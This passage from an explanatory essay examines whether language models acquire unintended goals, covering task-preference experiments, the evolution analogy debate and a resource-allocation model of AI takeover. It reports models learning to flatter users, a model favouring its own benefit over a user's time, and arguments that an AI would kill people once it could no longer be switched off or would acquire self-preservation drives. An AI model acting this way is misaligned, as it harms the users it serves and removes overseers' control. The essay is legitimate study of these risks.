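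Wang and colleagues conclude that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. But they could not test models that had only learned to predict text, so they cannot tell which preferences came from human writing and which from later training. The contemplative essays seem to come largely from human writing, since people with free time and no set subject often write about memory or silence and rarely about practical tasks.

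Another of their findings looks more like the result of a mistaken reward. Models strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The team suggests that this is left over from training on human ratings, which used to produce models that flattered their users. If raters mark down unwelcome truths, a model can learn to avoid questions that require them.

Anthropic has run similar tests on its own models. In 2025 it included options such as "Do nothing" among Claude Opus 4's choices, and it reports that 87.2 per cent of harmful tasks scored below them. Anthropic wanted that preference, but the results for Mythos Preview, from 3,600 tasks, are more surprising. The model showed a stronger preference for difficult tasks than earlier models did, and it especially favoured inventing languages and imaginary worlds.

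To find out what attracted Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed the tasks. The model liked inventing systems of music or mathematics as much as inventing languages, but it liked inventing a language much less when the task was only to make a simple word list. It seems to be attracted to complexity and novelty rather than language. In one case it chose to develop an art installation about an animal's sensory world rather than a cheap water filter, although it described the filter as more useful in its reasoning.

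Anthropic also asked the model to choose the more helpful task in each pair. The resulting ranking correlated at only 0.48 with the model's ranking by preference, whereas most other changes of wording gave correlations of 0.73 to 0.89. The model's preferences are therefore not just its estimate of what would help people most. Its liking for difficulty might be an unintended effect of rewarding it for solving hard problems in training. It might also come from human writing, in which simple tasks often bore clever characters. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

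### Habit or goal?

A habit is a tendency to do something when the situation prompts it, whereas a system with a goal chooses actions because it expects them to bring something about. A person who says "you know" in every sentence has a habit, and isn't trying to say it as often as possible. A habit can be as frequent as a goal-directed action, so counting a model's mentions of goblins cannot show whether they come from a habit or a goal.

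One test of whether a model has a goal is to block its usual way of reaching it. A chess player whose club closes looks for another club. A model with the goal of mentioning goblins would look for ways round a ban, perhaps by choosing file names that spelled out "goblin". OpenAI describes no such behaviour. Another test, which nobody seems to have tried, is to let the model choose its situation, for example by offering GPT-5.5 a choice between writing about folklore and tax.

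More time to think should also help a system pursue a goal, but it may weaken a habit. The website Arena.ai, which compares AI models, counted creature words in GPT-5.5's answers and found that their increase was especially noticeable outside the model's high-thinking mode. The two modes may differ in style for other reasons, but this result fits a habit better than a goal, and the available evidence suggests that the goblins were a verbal tic.

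Claude doesn't seem to seek out its spiritual conversations. When Anthropic let copies of Opus 4 end their conversation whenever they liked, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual part. If they had been trying to reach bliss, they should have carried on. Their behaviour in the safety tests is harder to dismiss, because there they drifted into spiritual talk despite having been assigned a task. But conversations could drift to the same place from different starting points without the models aiming for it, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

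When Anthropic showed Opus 4 some of the transcripts, the model described the conversations as joyous and said they should continue. This is weak evidence that it had steered towards them, because a model can call a state joyous without doing anything to bring it about, and training affects what models report about themselves. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 often makes this last point about its own answers.

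Task preferences come closer to being goals, because the model compares two options and acts on its choice. But people also work harder to satisfy a strong desire. Wang and colleagues mention that Zhou and Ackerman tried using models' preferences as incentives for better work, with no reliable effect. If a preference affects which of two tasks a model picks, but not how hard it works to get the one it prefers, it is much weaker than an amateur cellist's wish to play.

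A goal should also stay the same when unrelated details change. Anthropic asked models to choose between saving a user several hours of work and having Anthropic make a change that would benefit the model. Claude Opus 4.6 chose its own benefit 47 per cent of the time when the question was neutral, and 80 per cent when the question was presented as coming from Anthropic's model welfare team. The figure was 90 per cent with an added note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. It is hard to say which of these figures, if any, reflects the model's preferences.

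Preferences can even reverse when a model plays a different character. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, searched two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, for a pattern of activity that predicts which tasks they choose. The pattern they found normally gives harmful tasks lower scores than harmless ones, but the scores flipped when the model played an evil character. Such preferences may be real while they last, but they seem to belong to the character more than to the network that produces it. People playing a board game also adopt temporary goals, but they keep their other wishes while they play.

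The behaviour that looks most like play came from a test in which people sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", over and over. After about seven confused turns, it usually found a way to fill the time, often with a serial story that lasted 50 to 100 turns. In one, eleven animals from the land of Hi-topia set out to confront a villain called Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. The stories often built up to climaxes at round numbers, so the model had given itself a task that nobody had asked for, rather than just repeating a habit of style.

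But the model could not leave, and it often tried to get the user to say something else, so the stories may have been only a way to cope with a dull conversation. A better test would let the model end the conversation, or offer it an ordinary task halfway through the story. If it regularly finished the story first, even at the expense of something else it preferred, that would be much stronger evidence of a goal.

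## What human evolution is taken to show about AI goals

The unusual preferences of today's language models are mostly weak, and they may reveal little about what a far more capable AI would want. Some researchers therefore look to humans, the best-known case in which blind trial and error has produced minds that can plan years ahead. Natural selection favoured traits that spread genes, yet people want to sing, paint and play chess. The implications for AI depend partly on why people want these things.

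### One criterion, many desires

Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Genes become common only by leaving many copies, so he asks why selection did not produce people who care only about spreading their genes. Such people would eat because they needed food to reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets harmed them. They would not need to feel hunger, because knowing they would otherwise starve would be reason enough to eat.

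Yudkowsky argues that brains had to work long before any of them could reason about reproduction. An animal can't work out that fatty food in autumn will keep it alive through the winter and let it mate in spring, but it can enjoy the food. Selection therefore attached pleasure to things close at hand that usually led to offspring. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already liked. That took much less genetic change than rebuilding their motives around inclusive fitness, an idea nobody had until the twentieth century. He calls the result godshatter, because selection for the single criterion of fitness produced "a thousand shards of desire".

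Singing, dancing and playing are among his shards. He also lists Bach on a CD, along with chocolate and sex with birth control, as something people now seek whether or not it leads to children. This makes music a detached proxy, but the essay offers no evidence about music in particular. Pinker's by-product theory would support its argument equally well, because on either theory people lack the one goal that would have matched the criterion.

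### Squirrels and flatterers

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, applies the argument to AI. Squirrels hide nuts because they have an urge to. A squirrel that hid them as part of a plan to have young would have to understand winter, hunger and mating, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before a brain capable of that could evolve. The urge is also crude. According to a few studies, squirrels fail to recover more than 70 per cent of what they bury.

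Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a network's internal numbers, each improving its score a little. Yudkowsky and Soares think this process, like selection, keeps whatever improves behaviour soonest. In their example, training often rewarded language models for pleasing users, and the models seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter, which they follow even when a user is losing touch with reality. Models that wanted to help people would praise them only when praise was useful. But "help the user" and "make the user say you helped" fit the same training data, so nothing in the data favours the first.

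They conclude that a superintelligent AI would pursue something that looks pointless to people and cause human extinction as a side effect. Flattery supports only part of this. It is a proxy that human raters rewarded, and according to the supplement itself, theorists had predicted the problem for decades. The example is therefore good evidence that trained goals can be brittle, but not that they are unpredictable.

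### Does the argument need a new drive?

The AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala replied to arguments of this kind in 2023, saying he doubted that selection has a single target. Most peppered moths in England used to be light, which hid them from birds. Dark moths became common when factories blackened the surroundings with soot, and light ones returned when the air got cleaner. Sotala would say that selection favoured light colouring, then dark, then light again, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favoured each. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects more simply that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but it allows that defenders could restate the argument by comparing fitness to the score developers use in training.

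Sotala argued that selection gave people desires for many things, including sex, children and art, that people still have these desires, and that culture and circumstances affect how much weight each one gets. Computer games are new, but people play them to pass the time, enjoy a story, be with friends or feel competent, all of which hunter-gatherers wanted too. He suggested, with some caution about analogies in general, that an AI might keep to its trained goal even more reliably than people keep to theirs, because developers can keep rewarding the same thing.

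Leo Gao, who also works on AI safety, accepted most of these facts. He replied that moths changed colour because a different colour now helped them survive and reproduce, not at random, so it is reasonable to call survival and reproduction the target. He also said he had never heard anyone claim that a drive to make art had recently appeared from nowhere, and that the argument depends only on old drives having different effects in new conditions. Suppose an AI wants to make tiny metal squiggles. As long as people can turn it off, it pleases them, because otherwise it would make no squiggles. Once they can't, its behaviour changes completely, and the same desire leads it to kill them and make squiggles.

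Sotala then distinguished two forms of the argument. In the weak form, which he accepted, a goal keeps operating after conditions change, whatever its original purpose, so nobody can assume that an AI will go on doing what its developers intended. In the strong form, people now do things completely unrelated to what selection favoured, so an AI will probably depart from its intended goal until the goal is unrecognisable. Sotala thought the strong form depends on an unstated assumption that something like the drive to make art is new, because if people are mostly acting on the drives they always had, they have not departed far from what selection favoured.

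Gao answered that the weak form is the whole argument. Some drives, such as the drive to breathe, prescribe a particular behaviour. With others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, individuals must work out for themselves what to do, and they can end up doing something unprecedented. For most of history people could do little about smallpox, and then they eradicated it within a short time. They were acting on curiosity, altruism and fear of death, though an observer might have thought that humans had suddenly acquired a drive to eradicate diseases.

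This seems right, and it means that behaviour can change drastically without a new drive. Sotala's last reply was that our distant ancestors would have understood the eradicators. Told of sorcerers who had destroyed a disease for ever, they might have cheered. An AI whose goals developed in that way would still do things that people could recognise and mostly welcome.

But our ancestors would have cheered because they had the same drives as their descendants, whereas an AI's developers may not share its drives. Sotala's example is reassuring if the developers have managed to give the AI a concern for people, because that concern could survive a great increase in ability, but a liking for squiggles could survive just as well. Both men also assume that selection gave people a drive to make art, which the evidence from cave art and concerts does not establish.

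### Training a learner or designing one

The researcher Quintin Pope thinks evolution is the wrong comparison altogether. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is mainly about a predicted moment when an AI's abilities increase suddenly and the methods that kept it well behaved stop working, but its objection applies to goals too. Selection changes genomes, and each brain then does its own learning. A brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that selection makes one. Selection cannot correct a child who starts to learn the wrong thing, and most of what a person has learned disappears when that person dies. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the learner itself continually and can correct it as they go.

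Pope therefore concludes that prehistoric and modern people are separate training runs, not a single system trained in one environment and then released into another. A child who grows up with recorded music learns to like it from the start, so the difference between her and an Ice Age child is weak evidence about how a single trained AI would behave if its surroundings changed.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) instead compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to training, and an adult to the trained system. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do.) Engineers then take the place of evolution, and unlike evolution they understand what they are designing. Byrnes still expects very difficult problems with an AI's goals whichever comparison holds, and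 says he has no idea which case would be easier.

A thought experiment from the same debate explains why putting engineers in evolution's place might not help much. A designer called Ev makes the first humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and some sensible rewards: pain from injury, pleasure from sweet food, and an urge to explore. Today she would find humans exploring imaginary landscapes on a screen from home, taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them, and worrying about walking under ladders. Although Ev chose every reward herself, she could hardly have foreseen any of this in detail.

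Pope argues that once we understand why human evolution went as it did, and know that the same causes are absent from AI development, we should stop citing evolution even as an illustration. In his analogy, other carmakers have nothing to learn from one whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, since no past case works exactly like AI. This is a fair reply to the general rule, but it does little to answer Pope's specific point about separate training runs, which weakens any direct inference from modern human habits to the behaviour of a trained system.

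Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but think the differences make matters worse. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the supplement, points out that everything selection accumulated had to fit into about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes. Our ancestors did better if they seemed friendly, and with so little room, genes that made them truly friendly were a simple way to make them seem so. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of numbers and can store an enormous number of patterns of friendly conversation, so there is less need for the AI to be truly friendly.

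The same fact can support the opposite conclusion. *The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024) presents a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI. The optimist argues that selection gave our ancestors very little guidance because it acted only on which genes survived, and so it produced whatever odd drives happened to work. Developers can specify billions of examples of the exact output they want, which the optimist thinks leaves little room for such drives. Both arguments are plausible up to a point. Detailed training surely limits what a model does in situations like those in its training, but two models that behave equally well in those situations could still have different goals, and the difference might appear only in unfamiliar ones.

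### Dogs, chickens and tigers

Animal breeding may be a better comparison than evolution if the trouble with evolution is that nobody was in charge of it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably turn out that way, at least across the range of abilities that people have now. He thinks that if the cleverest of the friendly ones then carefully ran the programme, it might break down only at a level far beyond present human ability. Davis's optimist similarly expects that dogs bred for intelligence and loyalty would still be roughly loyal when they became cleverer than us.

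The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* answers with breeding experiments that went wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of having fewer young. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. The optimist replies that a breeder could have foreseen this by thinking carefully about the selection pressure, since bullying is an easy way for a hen to lay more than her neighbours. In both cases the animals did what the breeders rewarded, but the breeders rewarded the wrong thing, as happened with the reward that filled ChatGPT's answers with goblins.

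A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, used tigers to illustrate a different kind of failure. Tigers look bright orange to people, but their prey can hardly tell orange from green. Selection affected only how tigers looked to prey, and how they looked to anyone else was left to chance. Developers similarly select only on what they test, so an AI could have an obvious oddity that no test covers. The tiger example is much closer to a spurious goal, because nothing rewarded tigers for looking orange to humans.

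The tiger argument relies on there being very many ways to pass a test. Critics answer that neural networks are strongly biased towards simple solutions, and that it still has to be shown whether the simplest solution is the one the developers wanted. The staff member replied that this bias is real but gives only limited reassurance as long as nobody knows how to choose the right training data. The disagreement is therefore about what trained networks actually learn, which examples of tigers and dogs cannot settle.

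*The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, describes a separate argument from Dan Hendrycks, who predicts that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. These drives would be the most familiar kind of proxy goal, so the arts have little bearing on his prediction.

### The trouble with ice cream

Yudkowsky and Soares often use ice cream to illustrate how evolved tastes can lead to strange preferences. Yudkowsky explained that nothing in our ancestors' surroundings combined so much sugar, salt and fat. One critic pointed out that this is false, because a forager could have mixed honey with an equal weight of animal fat. Honey is 82 per cent sugar, so the mixture would be 41 per cent sugar and 50 per cent fat, compared with roughly 20 per cent sugar and 10 per cent fat in ice cream. Yet people prefer ice cream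 to honey mixed with fat.

A defender of the ice cream example conceded the point and said that it made the example better, though harder to explain. People like ice cream frozen and dislike it melted, which is hard to connect with anything in the lives of early humans. A desire for as much sugar and fat as possible would have made their diet easy to predict. The critic suggested that cold may dull a defence against overly sweet food, so that people can eat more sugar before it puts them off. If that guess is right, the preference for frozen ice cream is an effect of a mechanism that evolved earlier.

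Another objection is that people learn to want ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, rather than evolving to like it, as Pope's and Byrnes's comparisons would suggest. On this view, the example is about learning within a lifetime, and the closest parallel is an AI that learns during training what it is rewarded for.

In Davis's dialogue, the optimist thinks that aliens who had studied early humans could have predicted that their civilised descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun, and not about the frequency of their genes. The pessimist agrees that sensible aliens could have predicted this, but says they could also predict the goals a trained language model would have, and that these would be nothing like helpfulness. The aliens could perhaps have predicted that humans would care about fun, but whether they could have predicted string quartets depends on which explanation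 of music is correct.

### What each explanation would imply

Suppose first that the arts are working proxies, as storytelling may be among the Agta if good storytellers raise more children because of their stories. Then selection rewarded the desire for art, and the desire still helps people reproduce, so it is no evidence that spurious goals exist. Anyone who knew everything that had helped our ancestors reproduce could in principle have listed this desire in advance. For AI, this would suggest that developers should look for unintended goals among the things they rewarded. The search could still be difficult, because selection rewarded storytelling indirectly, through popularity and gifts of rice.

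If listening to recorded music is a detached proxy for choosing a mate or keeping friends, the goal was again something that selection rewarded, and the danger comes from a change in conditions. No test the aliens ran before the invention of recording would have revealed that people might spend their evenings listening to recordings of dead singers. The aliens might have foreseen this by asking what had to be true for the desire to be useful, such as the singer being nearby. Developers can ask the same about a model's goals, but a very capable AI would change its own conditions, possibly in ways the developers had not considered.

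By-products are harder to predict. On Pinker's theory, selection favoured a liking for each ingredient of music, and people found the combination themselves. If AI goals arise this way, a list of everything the developers rewarded would contain the ingredients but not the combination, and a more capable system would find more combinations. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, treats kindness as an accident of this sort. Our ancestors may have predicted other people by using their own brains as a model, so that seeing somebody drop a rock on a toe gave the observer a twinge of pain too.

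A runaway taste would be the least predictable, because in Lande's model similar populations can end up with different tastes. If human art began that way, the aliens could not have predicted which art people would like from knowing what selection rewarded. But a runaway needs a loop in which tastes and the traits they favour reinforce each other. AI training has such a loop when one model's judgements or answers help to train the next. Unlike peahens, developers who noticed the loop could break it by bringing in fresh human judgements.

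If these tastes are cultural inventions, the implications are different, because people acquire them after natural selection has shaped their brains. Guitarists learned to like distortion within a few decades, and the Northern Aché apparently lost dancing without any change in their genes. The AI equivalent would be goals that a system picks up during use, from its own notes or from other systems. An AI released with only harmless goals might later acquire harmful ones. But goals of this kind may also be the easiest to change, since people can drop what the previous generation learned.

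### How much harm a strange goal could do

Even if spurious goals are common, they need not be dangerous. A fondness for goblin metaphors does almost no harm. The harm depends on how much weight the system gives a goal relative to its other goals, and on what the system can do. Suits's golfer George ruins his own family for golf but lacks the power to ruin other families, whereas an absolute ruler with the same passion might turn farmland into golf courses.

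A simple calculation shows that weight matters in more than one way. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between people's welfare, *h*, and some strange goal, *s*, and tries to maximise

*V* = 0.99 log *h* + 0.01 log *s*

The logarithms mean that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so the AI does best by spending 99 units on people and one on the strange goal, which people could accept. If extra units never lose value, so that *V* = 0.99*h* + 0.01*s*, it spends all 100 on people. But if the weights in this second formula were 0.49 for people and 0.51 for the strange goal, people would get nothing. How much a small change in weight can matter therefore depends on whether extra units lose value.

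In either formula, if the weight on people's welfare is zero, the AI gives them no resources, however innocent its other goals are. Omitting a goal can therefore be far worse than adding a spurious one. The calculation leaves out the direct harm a strange goal could cause, such as a goal of doing something to people, but the allocation of resources is enough to produce the scenario that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Their AI has other goals and, though it hates no one, has no reason to leave people the land and energy they need.

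Humans are a clear example of an omitted goal, that of spreading their genes. Soares has asked readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with reasoning that does the same job for their genes better. A being that cared about its genes would accept. Another writer pointed out that a man could have hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, with less effort than many people put into video games, yet hardly any man does. Sotala replied that selection never favoured donating because there were no sperm banks in prehistory. That explains why humans lack the goal, but they still lack it.

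Many people want children, which is close to wanting to pass on their genes. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, 78 per cent of respondents either had children or wanted them. But parents love their children as people, and Soares observes that few would think all was lost if their children could somehow live on without DNA. An AI might care about people as parents care about their children, or it might care about them as parents care about genes, only as long as people came with something else it valued. Both relationships exist in the human case, which is one reason the two sides can each find support in it.

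Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument requires only that people do not have the goal of spreading their genes. That would remain true even if every song and painting were a proxy that still helped to spread them. Proof that music is a completely new goal would add little to the argument, because it would not show that learners fail to value what they were rewarded for. It also would not show how powerful AI systems will become.

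### Origins and worth

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a value's origin does not settle its worth. Yudkowsky and Soares call human desires brittle proxies but also everything worth fighting for, and they add that a child is no less wonderful because its growth is a chemical process. Nobody would have a reason to stop listening to music if it turned out to be an evolutionary by-product, or "auditory cheesecake", and proof that singing once helped people reproduce would not make bad singing any better.

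In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky thinks it is good that people care about many things and not only about copying their genes, but he admits that he judges this with tastes for novelty and complexity that evolution gave him. He sees no way to judge from outside all such tastes and does not think one is needed. An AI with a passion for some pattern that nobody meant it to like could say the same about its own tastes. Its passion would not be worthless merely because it came from a mistake in training, but people would still have to decide, by their own values, how much of the world to let the AI use for it.
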